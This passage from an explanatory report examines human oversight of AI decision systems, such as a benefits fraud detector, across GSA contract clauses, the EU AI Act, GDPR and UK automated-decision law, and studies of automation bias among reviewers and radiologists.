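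Few caseworkers can read an audit trail that they must request through an API, so an agency that buys a product without its own screens has to build them. Ownership of the logs could also matter. In March, GSA counted logs and metadata (data about other data) among the outputs that the government owns, but according to Mondaq, the final clause excludes them. An agency that expects appeals years after a contract ends may not be able to rely on its general rights over government data to get the logs, and should ask for copies in its order.

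People who oversee a system also need to know when it changes. A caseworker may have learned that the fraud system often misreads hospital letters, but a new version may fix that fault and introduce another. In March GSA asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to let the government try a major new version for 30 days before the old one was retired, or 15 days for a minor version. According to FedScoop, the final clause gives contractors seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes outputs less accurate. Caseworkers could therefore spend up to a week checking for the old version's mistakes instead of the new one's.

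The clause requires suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours if the incidents may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. A wrong flag would not normally trigger this duty. For ordinary errors, the March draft required a separate channel for officials to report concerns without classifying them as incidents. Without such a channel, a caseworker who notices the same mistake in 30 files may have nobody at the supplier to tell.

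### Which products and companies the clause reaches

The clause covers fewer products than the March draft did. Suppose a conventional statistical model calculates the fraud scores and an LLM writes only the short explanations. The supplier could argue that the LLM is "incidental or ancillary" to the product. If that is right, the clause is automatically deleted from the contract unless the contracting officer, the official who handles the purchase, decides otherwise, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). The clause would then not require traceability for the model that decides whose payment stops, and the agency would have to write that requirement into its own order.

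Outsourced services create a similar gap. The March draft applied to AI that a contractor was "providing or using" to perform the contract, but the final clause leaves out systems that a contractor uses internally and the government neither buys nor accesses. A company that processes claims for the agency might sort them with its own LLM and send the agency only its recommendations. Officials would act on them without any right under the clause to see how the LLM had handled a file. Legal 500 notes that other contract terms on the use of government information still apply, but these may not provide any means of oversight.

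GSA's June draft exempted LLMs inside common commercial products such as word processors, according to Holland & Knight. GSA then broadened the clause again on this point, and the final version expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, FedScoop reports.

GSA also revised which companies in the supply chain should comply. In March it made the contractor responsible for every "service provider", meaning any company that provided, operated or licensed the AI system without being a party to the contract. The June draft divided these companies into LLM developers, system operators, system integrators and service providers, with a separate companion clause for each role. The prime contractor had to pass the right clause down to each company.

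The final clause instead requires a subcontractor to comply if it handles government data while designing, developing, deploying, operating or monitoring the AI system. Mondaq reports that GSA took these task categories from a risk framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US standards body. It also reports that the final text still mentions the four roles from June but no longer defines them.

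This approach fits the division of duties fairly well. A hosting company that stores claims and runs the model can log what the system did with each file. A developer that only publishes a model for download never sees a claim, so it has nothing to log. But it knows how it trained the model and where the model tends to fail, and the integrator has to get that information by some means other than logs.

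### Human review by the supplier's staff

GSA's data rules make it difficult for a supplier to offer its own employees as the humans in the loop, for instance as a team that reads a sample of flags each night. The March draft required "eyes off" handling, under which a supplier's staff could review government data only where strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. The supplier had to log and justify each review and let the government see the log. Holland & Knight lists this requirement among the key obligations of the June draft as well.

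The final clause still requires access to be necessary. FedScoop reports that companies providing hosting, technical support, security, maintenance and similar services may access government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. A supplier could hardly justify the nightly team under this clause if the system runs without it, unless the agency had made the team's reviews part of the contract.

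The restriction protects claimants, who gave their bank statements to a benefits agency and probably do not expect a software company's employees to read them. But because of it, people who know the system well rarely see its mistakes on real claims. GSA's March draft required suppliers to check their systems' outputs regularly against verified sources, but excluded outputs produced for the government. A supplier would have had to use other material for these checks, and could have missed a fault that appears only with this agency's forms.

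The ban on training removes another form of human involvement. The March draft barred suppliers from using government data to train or improve models, and the final clause does so unless the contract expressly authorises it. The March draft counted anything officials submitted to the system as government data and also gave the government ownership of their feedback. If a caseworker rejected a flag and typed "wrong person", the supplier could not have used that correction to improve the product it sells to others. This would break the cycle of feedback and retraining that Ouyang and colleagues described, even though the agency's staff would be producing the kind of judgement that developers pay for.

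The government had legitimate ways round this. An official could have told the supplier, without enclosing any files, that its system treats late filing as fraud, and the supplier could presumably have acted on the complaint. The draft also allowed for customised models, trained under the contract for the government's exclusive use. In a customised fraud system, caseworkers' corrections might reduce wrong flags at this agency without benefiting the supplier's other customers.

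The eyes-off rule was a default that an agency could override in its order. The March draft also let the two sides revise the paragraphs on data by agreement, but not the paragraph on human oversight. An agency that wants the supplier's experts to audit 100 flags a month can therefore ask for this openly and specify who may read the files and for how long.

The supplier's staff can still label other data, test the product before release and investigate incidents, but they can review live cases only for a reason the contract allows. A supplier that tells a federal buyer "our people check every output" should expect the buyer to ask what permits its staff to read the outputs. Without such permission, the agency's staff may be the only people who regularly see the system's errors.

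### The objection from companies that do not control the model

A contractor that integrates another company's model can't inspect how the model was trained or stop the developer from changing it. Legal 500 warns that such a contractor may still have to meet the clause's requirements, and may depend on the developer to tell it about system changes, security incidents and modifications made for foreign governments. Mondaq argued that the June draft had not resolved the "central tension" of imposing duties that AI systems, and their providers' standard terms, might not be able to meet.

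The objection is stronger against some duties than others. The integrator writes the software that retrieves claims, applies the threshold, sends flags to caseworkers and stops payments, so it can log those steps and add a stop control without the developer's help. But it may not know when the developer's service directs some queries to a smaller, cheaper model, and the March draft asked for the reason behind each such choice. The integrator can also give notice that the model has become less accurate only if the developer tells it or its own tests show it.

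Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, raised a related difficulty. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, said the duties that the June draft passed down to these developers were unworkable. A developer that publishes a model may have no contract with the integrator and may not know that a benefits agency uses it. Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, quoted by FedScoop, proposed that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

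GSA largely accepted this argument when it tied subcontractors' duties to the handling of government data. It also asked contractors to use "best efforts" to vet their AI subcontractors. According to Legal 500, a contractor may rely on a subcontractor's attestations and existing audit or certification documents as proof of this vetting. According to FedScoop, if the government terminates a contract for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the affected order.

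However, GSA did not release the prime contractor from responsibility. A GSA spokesperson told Will (2026, *'Hallelujah'*) that the agency was using stakeholders' feedback to clarify contractors' obligations and "improve commercial workability". The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, welcomed many of the improvements but told Will that several areas could still discourage companies from selling to the government.

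GSA's position is defensible, at least on oversight. The agency has a contract with the integrator and usually none with the developer, so it needs the integrator to answer for the whole product. The integrator can demand records and notices from the developer, or choose a different model if the developer refuses. This works less well when only a few developers offer a suitable model, because a small integrator can't dictate terms to them. The agency may then receive a subcontractor's signed assurance that logs exist, but not learn what they contain until a claimant appeals.

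### What agencies must do and what contractors must declare

The agency's duty to oversee comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how federal agencies manage their work. Its memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to ensure human oversight of "high-impact" uses of AI, which are broadly those where an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A system that stops benefit payments would very likely qualify.

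The March draft connected the two sets of duties by making the contractor supply, on request, whatever the government needed to complete the impact assessment that M-25-21 requires. The agency could then check before deployment whether the logs and controls suited the caseworkers who would use them. If an agency decides that a use is not high-impact, the contractor may still have to provide the means of oversight, but the memorandum's specific duty to use them does not apply.

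Another OMB memorandum, M-26-04, requires vendors to tell agencies how they built, trained and modified an LLM, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). The memorandum implements an executive order that requires federal agencies to buy only "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral models. It exempts national security systems, models under free open-source licences and models that a contractor uses incidentally for administration. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their procurement policies.

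An agency might learn from a supplier's answers under M-26-04 that people labelled the training data or that an AI system did most of the testing, but it would not learn whether a caseworker can release a payment. GSA's clause also covers one aspect of development, by requiring contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to design and train an LLM to give accurate and objective answers. This duty concerns the quality of the answers, and a supplier could meet it with AI feedback or human labels.

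The March draft does not require contractors to certify that a product was developed or deployed with a human in the loop. It does not use that phrase, and it leaves "human oversight" undefined. It requires contractors to certify only that they have deleted the government's data at the end of the contract. MeriTalk's and FedScoop's accounts of the final clause mention no certification of human involvement either.

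GSA's own rules discourage such certifications. Under the regulation in Koses (2026), *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, GSA's acquisition regulation may require a contractor certification only if a federal statute, 41 U.S.C. 1304, allows it. That statute allows the requirement if another statute specifically imposes it or if the head of the agency approves a written justification.

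A contract can impose a duty without requiring a certification. If the fraud system has no usable log, the agency can complain that the contractor has not delivered what it promised, even if no one certified that the system had one. If the agency also wants a certification, it could base it on things its staff can try for themselves. For example, the contractor could certify that "on 3 May, agency staff viewed the recorded steps for ten test claims, released a withheld payment and suspended the system". The agency could check each part of that statement with its staff, but it would still have to give caseworkers enough time to use these controls on real claims.

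## The view that oversight requires a person able to notice and correct errors

The third view is that at least one of the people supervising the system in use must be able to notice a wrong flag and change what happens to the claimant, and that both the supplier and the agency have to prepare for this. An agency can have complete logs and a working stop control and still withhold rent money from the wrong Alex Morgan, because the caseworker had 200 flags to clear that day and never opened the file. EU lawmakers wrote a version of this view into the AI Act, and researchers have tried to define what such a supervisor needs.

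### What suppliers must provide under Article 14

Article 14 of the Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, including those used in employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. A system that stops benefit payments would almost certainly be one. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 2026, high-risk systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". Labelling and release approval end before that period begins, so they cannot satisfy the article by themselves. But the screens and controls that the overseer needs are development work, which the provider has to finish before release.

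Under the second paragraph, oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A supplier that knows its labels treat late filing as fraud should therefore correct the labels instead of leaving caseworkers to catch the resulting errors. The paragraph also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which would plausibly include caseworkers confirming flags in batches of fifty to meet a target.

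Under the third paragraph, the measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. The provider can build them into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For instance, the fraud system's provider could build a screen that shows the source documents and instruct the agency to give each caseworker no more than 40 flags a day.

The fourth paragraph lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

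| What the overseer must be able to do | An example in the fraud system |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that it often misreads hospital letters, and see that flags in one district have doubled |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Know that people tend to accept a high score without checking the file |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know what a score of 0.83 means and which documents produced it |
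| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output | Reject a flag and release the payment |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Suspend flagging without leaving earlier payments frozen |

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead a person to reject it. The provider only has to help people stay aware of this tendency, but a caseworker who knows about it may still give in to it. Outside a factory, stopping a system also may not bring it to a "safe state". A robot arm is usually safe when it stops moving, but if the stop control leaves every flagged payment frozen, claimants cannot pay their rent.

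The fifth paragraph of Article 14 applies only to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers this rule disproportionate. Article 14 itself requires human confirmation before action only for these systems. For other high-risk systems, a supervisor who is on the loop may be enough.

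*Recital 73*, an introductory passage of the Act that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that a system should, where appropriate, have built-in limits it cannot override. The fraud system could have a built-in cap on the number of payments it may stop in one day, and only the agency could raise that cap.

### What the agency must do under Article 26

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an agency that deploys an AI system to assign oversight to staff who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The General Services Administration's clause also divides the work between supplier and buyer, but it lets the agency decide what qualities the supervisor needs.

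The agency must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. An agency with slow appeals should keep them longer.

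Article 26 lets the deployer organise its own resources. It does not limit the number of flags per caseworker or set a minimum time for reviewing each one. An agency could appoint a trained official with full authority to reject flags but give them 30 seconds per file. A claimant could argue that this official lacked "the necessary support", but the article does not define that phrase.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, lawmakers postponed them in the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments published in July 2026. The starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include access to essential services, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the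 amendments are in force.

The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers originally had to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among people who work with AI. They now have to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Future of Privacy Forum says the core obligations for high-risk systems did not change, so an agency will still need competent and trained overseers from December 2027.

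### Data protection law and the nominal reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives EU claimants a right to protection from decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based "solely" on automated processing. Privacy Track's short guide *Automated Individual Decision-Making* lists three exceptions, for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) links the rule to an €825 million fine on Uber.

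Baum and Laux point out that Article 22, as worded, depends on whether a person was present in the chain of decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act depends on whether that person oversaw it effectively. Wilson and colleagues warned that an agency could try to exploit Article 22's wording by having a caseworker click "confirm" on every flag.

The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in its *SCHUFA* judgment (C-634/21), which concerned a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to give someone a contract. By the same reasoning, if caseworkers almost always follow the fraud score, the score may already be the decision, and their clicks would not take it outside Article 22. Baum and Laux caution that whether a given score counts as a decision remains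 a separate question of legal interpretation.

Since 5 February 2026, the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has treated a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person.

In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (March 2026), the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says a reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, be able to influence the outcome, and have the authority to alter it. The reviewer should also have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and should take the relevant data into account. All this applies to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough.

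In its draft, the ICO also rejects the strong form of the first view, at least for this law. Designing or building a system does not count as meaningful involvement, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person and cannot change the outcome. Entering data for a system that then makes the decision does not count either. One of the ICO's examples of solely automated decision-making is a system that profiles people to work out whether they are entitled to a social security benefit.

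A UK agency may still be allowed to use the system without meaningful human involvement in its decisions, but it must tell claimants about them and let claimants make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO's summary of the change, "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Stricter conditions apply to decisions based even partly on sensitive data such as health records. Because the fraud system reads hospital letters, the agency would need either explicit consent covering all the personal data behind the decision, or both a basis in law or contract and a substantial public interest.

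LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, notes that human review can take place before or after a decision. Review beforehand helps determine whether the decision is solely automated, and data protection law can also require review. An officer who reopens a case after a complaint may restore a payment, but only after the claimant has gone without it.

Parts of the UK test are still unsettled. The ICO's consultation closed in May 2026, and in November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming. Ministers can also make regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. The intelligence services already have a looser test, which is met if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement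 meaningful involvement inconsistently.

The UK test and Article 14 could lead to different conclusions about the same design. Suppose a flagged payment stops after an hour unless a caseworker objects. Under the ICO's draft, stopping the payment is a solely automated decision if nobody opens the flag in that hour. The design might still comply with Article 14 if trained staff can actually monitor the flags and reverse them.

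### Whether a required approver can also oversee

Baum and Laux give a theoretical reason to prefer Article 14's approach. They define a human overseer as someone who is "systematically prepared" and in a position to consciously monitor a system and intervene, in order to substantially reduce the risks from AI. They conclude that a system can have a human in the loop without having oversight. The caseworker who confirms 200 flags unread, for example, is necessary to the process because no payment stops without the click, but does nothing to reduce the risk of a wrong flag.

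They also make the stronger claim that overseers in that role are always on the loop and never a necessary step in making a decision. A well-designed arrangement with a person on the loop may then protect people better than one with a person in the loop, as Article 22 of the GDPR appears to require.

One objection is that a required approver can also supervise. A trained caseworker who reads every file before confirming the flag meets Baum and Laux's definition of an overseer. They allow one person to hold both roles but insist that the roles remain distinct. The distinction matters little to the claimant, whose payment continues whether the caseworker refuses to confirm a wrong flag or cancels one that would otherwise have taken effect.

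The weaker claim therefore still holds despite the reply. The stronger one is mostly about how to name roles, and it isn't a reason to remove required approvals. But Baum and Laux do identify a real problem with combining the roles of approver and overseer, since the approver is part of the process that the overseer is supposed to judge. If the agency measures caseworkers by the number of flags they clear, each rejection that needs a written explanation counts against them.

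Supervising from outside is also difficult, because a supervisor who only watches must stay alert without the engagement that comes from taking part. Baum and Laux cite Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation", which found that automation often leaves people with a harder task and less practice at it.

They suggest two remedies where one person has to do both jobs. An organisation can add an independent overseer at another level, such as an auditor who looks for patterns across thousands of flags. It can also show approvers where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark. The benefits agency could mix test claims with known answers into the queue and tell caseworkers afterwards which ones they got wrong.

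Long use of a system can also erode independent judgement. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and gradually adopts its way of recognising danger. Similarly, a caseworker who has read fraud scores for five years may come to find late forms suspicious because the system gives them high scores. The caseworker can still reject a flag but is less likely to see a reason to.

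A low number of rejections does not show whether oversight is working. Baum and Laux note that a supervisor who watches attentively and rightly leaves an output alone has still overseen it, because the supervisor would have corrected a defective one. An agency that sees no rejections for a month may have an excellent system or an inattentive caseworker, and has to test the caseworker to find out.

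### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing and say its main purpose is to reduce risk. They argue that a person is effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much of it a person needs depends on the setting. Someone who works beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while an admissions officer may only need to disregard a tool's recommendation and report problems to its provider. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or actions that the workplace ignores by default. A "reject" button would be a pseudo-option if every flag the overseer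 rejected went to a manager who always reinstated it.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it. The overseer has to understand what the system is doing, which risks are present, which interventions are possible and what each would lead to. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary. In Alex Morgan's case, the caseworker needs to know both dates of birth and how to release the payment, but not how the model calculates its score.

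Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it out, which includes keeping one's attention on the task. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which could be so dull that anyone's mind would wander. In that case, a more conscientious employee would not solve the problem, because the job itself causes it.

An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk. A caseworker who earns a bonus for each payment withheld may have the power, knowledge and concentration to catch a wrong flag but still let it pass. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the four conditions, notes that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions. It suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

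Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility. If so, an agency cannot make a caseworker responsible for a wrong flag merely by collecting a signature. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than participants who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. The finding is about how participants saw their own role and does not show how well they would have prevented a crash.

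The four conditions describe the overseer, not the results, and someone could arguably meet all of them and still miss errors. Gaube and colleagues, whose framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, judge oversight by its outcomes. They define it as people monitoring an AI system and intervening when necessary, with the goal of sufficiently reducing its risks. They consider it effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

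They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, as when caseworkers process claims by hand during a breakdown. In error detection, people identify bad outputs and decide whether to override them. Synergy requires them to override bad outputs and leave good ones alone reliably enough that the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

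Neither approach settles how much risk an overseer must remove. Baum and Laux require a "substantial" reduction, but admit that there is no agreed standard for what is safe enough.

### How much a reviewer changes

A short formula makes it possible to compare designs. Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, and d the probability that a reviewer detects a wrong one. Let a be the probability that the reviewer then corrects it, and f the probability that the reviewer wrongly overrides a correct output. The final error rate is

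e(1 − da) + (1 − e)f.

The first term represents the errors that remain after review, and the second represents the errors that review introduces. Epistemic access and self-control mainly affect d, while causal power and fitting intentions mainly affect a. Synergy, as Gaube and colleagues use the term, also requires a small f.

Sterz and colleagues describe the published research on human oversight as mixed. All the inputs in the following example are invented. A fraud system raises 10,000 flags a year and 5% of them are wrong, so without review 500 honest claimants would lose a payment. Caseworkers detect 40% of the wrong flags (200) and correct 90% of those (180), which leaves 320 uncorrected. They also dismiss 1% of the 9,500 correct flags, releasing 95 fraudulent claims for payment. The total is 415 errors, 17% fewer than the 500 without review.

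The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at these values.

| Situation | Errors in 10,000 flags |
|---|---|
| No reviewer | 500 |
| Reviewer with d = 40%, a = 90%, f = 1% | 415 |
| Detection (d) rises to 80% | 235 |
| Detection (d) falls to 20% | 505 |
| Wrong overrides (f) fall to zero | 320 |
| Wrong overrides (f) rise to 2% | 510 |
| Correction (a) falls to 50% | 495 |
| The system improves, so that e = 1% | 163, against 100 with no reviewer |

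A reviewer reduces the total only if eda is greater than (1 − e)f. With the other inputs unchanged, caseworkers must detect just over 21% of wrong flags, or wrongly override fewer than about 1.9% of correct ones, to reduce the total. In the last row, the improved system leaves few errors to catch, but caseworkers can still mistakenly override thousands of correct flags. Once the system's error rate drops below about 2.7%, the same caseworkers add more errors than they remove. An agency that installs a better version should therefore check whether its review still helps.

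The total also gives equal weight to two different harms. Review reduces the number of honest people who lose a payment from 500 to 320, or by 36%, but it also results in 95 payments to people who committed fraud. If the agency thinks withholding rent money from an honest claimant is much worse than paying a dishonest one, it could reasonably keep its reviewers even when f is 2% and they slightly increase the total.

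Reviewing all 10,000 flags at 30 seconds each takes about 83 hours and reduces the total number of errors by 85, which is roughly one hour per error. That is little work, but a caseworker can hardly read a bank statement and a hospital letter in 30 seconds, so a detection rate of 40% may be too optimistic. Ten minutes a case would take about 1,667 hours. If the extra time doubled detection to 80%, it would prevent 180 more errors, at nearly nine extra hours each.

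The agency could save time by sending people only the doubtful cases. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system proposes a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set has one answer, the system decides alone, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, having people choose from such a set made the combined decisions more accurate. But as with active learning, people may never see the mistakes the system makes with high confidence.

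An average detection rate can also hide who benefits from the review. Suppose 200 of the 500 wrong flags come from mixed-up identities and 300 from the faulty rule about late filing, and caseworkers detect 85% of the first group and 10% of the second. The overall rate is still 40%. After correction, 47 people with mixed-up identities and 273 late filers lose a payment. More time per file would do little for the late filers, because a single file does not reveal the faulty rule. An analyst who compared hundreds of flags with the results of later investigations would be much more likely to find the fault.

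## Whether adding a human reviewer improves decisions

The fraud example used invented detection and override rates, but researchers have measured how well people catch a machine's errors. How good the results look depends on the comparison. A doctor with an AI tool may diagnose more accurately than the same doctor alone, yet less accurately than the tool alone. Before buying a fraud system, an agency needs to know whether the system would improve its caseworkers' decisions. A requirement for human review assumes that caseworkers improve on the system's flags, and once the system is in use, the agency needs to know whether they do.

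### The sceptics' case

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills and guidance. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies require, and that the policies give governments an excuse to use faulty systems. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular output, such as a caseworker's decision about a case the algorithm has flagged.

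Twenty of the documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 rely on human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that restrictions on solely automated decisions change little because people already make the final decision in many of the most disputed uses, such as criminal sentencing. In other uses, an agency can get around the restriction by adding the kind of nominal reviewer that Wilson and colleagues warned about.

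Discretion helps only if people override the right outputs. Green cites research in which London police officers checking live facial recognition matches judged them correct at three times the true rate. American judges erred the other way, frequently overriding a risk-scoring tool's advice to release defendants before trial and often treating Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Telling reviewers to override more often might have helped in London, but it could have put more American defendants in jail.

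Policies that call for "meaningful" input often recommend explaining the system's outputs. In several studies that Green cites, explanations led people to trust recommendations more, even wrong ones. Automation bias also persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

Green thinks the task itself is part of the problem. An agency buys a fraud system because it predicts fraud better than caseworkers do, then asks those caseworkers to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own. He finds a similar contradiction in *State v. Loomis*. A risk score is useful only if it sometimes changes a decision, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider one as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score.

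Green also argues that a human reviewer makes a bad system easier to defend. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly incorrect. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would hold the chief and the vendors responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

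*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives this pattern its name. A "moral crumple zone" protects a technology's reputation by putting the blame for a failure on the nearest human operator, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators had to infer the water level from a tank that stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, though managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that set off the accident.

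Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that coverage focused on them and overlooked the people who had designed the control room and let maintenance lapse. A caseworker who sees a score of 0.83, but not the record behind it, could be blamed in the same way. A few famous accidents cannot show how often this happens, but they give agencies a reason to ask, before disciplining a reviewer, what that reviewer could have known.

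In his broader survey of the research, Green also mentions an exception. Staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. So the evidence does not show that review always fails, and later experiments help to explain when it works.

### What experiments have found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g,

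g = J(M₁ − M₂)/s,

where M₁ and M₂ are the average results of the two arrangements, s is the standard deviation of individual results, and J is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1. A g of 0.5 therefore means a difference of about half a standard deviation.

People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The result depended heavily on which was better. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

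Vaccaro and colleagues compare experiments that used the same screen and an AI system with the same accuracy, 73%, for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people using the AI scored 69%, four percentage points below the AI alone. When identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and people using the AI scored 90%, 17 points above the AI alone. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment.

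This average result is unfavorable for an agency whose system outperforms its caseworkers, but the researchers estimate that about 98% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. Most of the experiments took place on researchers' own platforms, and about 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options. On open-ended tasks such as writing, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, but the gain was not statistically significant.

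The AI systems in these experiments are also old. Newer systems are better at many tasks, so the AI could more often be better than the person, which is the case where adding a reviewer makes decisions worse. Newer systems' mistakes may also be easier or harder to spot, and experiments that ended by 2023 cannot settle which. Showing people an explanation, or the AI's level of confidence, made no significant difference on average, so a supplier that adds explanations to its flags still has to test whether caseworkers catch more errors.

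*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examines how radiologists respond to wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

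| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Estimated score on the 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column applies the measured rates to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Copying every suggestion would have scored 70%, so only the very experienced readers improved on the advice, and only slightly. By the same estimate, an inexperienced reader would correct two or three of the 12 wrong suggestions but reject nearly six of the 28 right ones.

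The system was a simulation, which is one reason *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice. Using a simulation also means that newer models have not made the experiment obsolete, since it measured how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI. But the experiment compared right advice with wrong advice, so it did not measure how the same radiologists would have done with no advice.

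*Automation bias in action*, a University of Nottingham study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues published in July 2026, compared how well people read mammograms with and without AI. It tracked the eyes of ten readers from England's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They first read the mammograms alone, then read with a commercial AI tool six weeks later, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. In cases where the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. They also fixed their eyes on these images slightly less often.

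However, the readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases in which the tool wrongly marked a healthy breast, up from 21% when they read alone. The tool's scores may have reassured them. On one normal mammogram, where the tool gave its marks scores of only 10% and 35%, the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two.

A tool that misleads people in this way can still help them overall. In the Nottingham test set, the tool missed 14 cancers and found 26. Readers would need to gain about 17 percentage points on the cancers it found to make up for a loss of 32 points on those it missed. If the tool missed only one cancer in ten, a gain of less than four points would be enough. These figures are rough because medians do not combine exactly. RSNA (2025), a radiology society, publicised a study that found AI support made radiologists more accurate at detecting breast cancer.

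Reviewers do not always follow wrong advice. Radiologists in a Milan study followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. But a reviewer who notices a mistake may not correct it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists sometimes rated an image correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, but in 19.4% of those cases they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the estimate. Similarly, a caseworker at the benefits agency might see that a claim looks honest and confirm the flag anyway.

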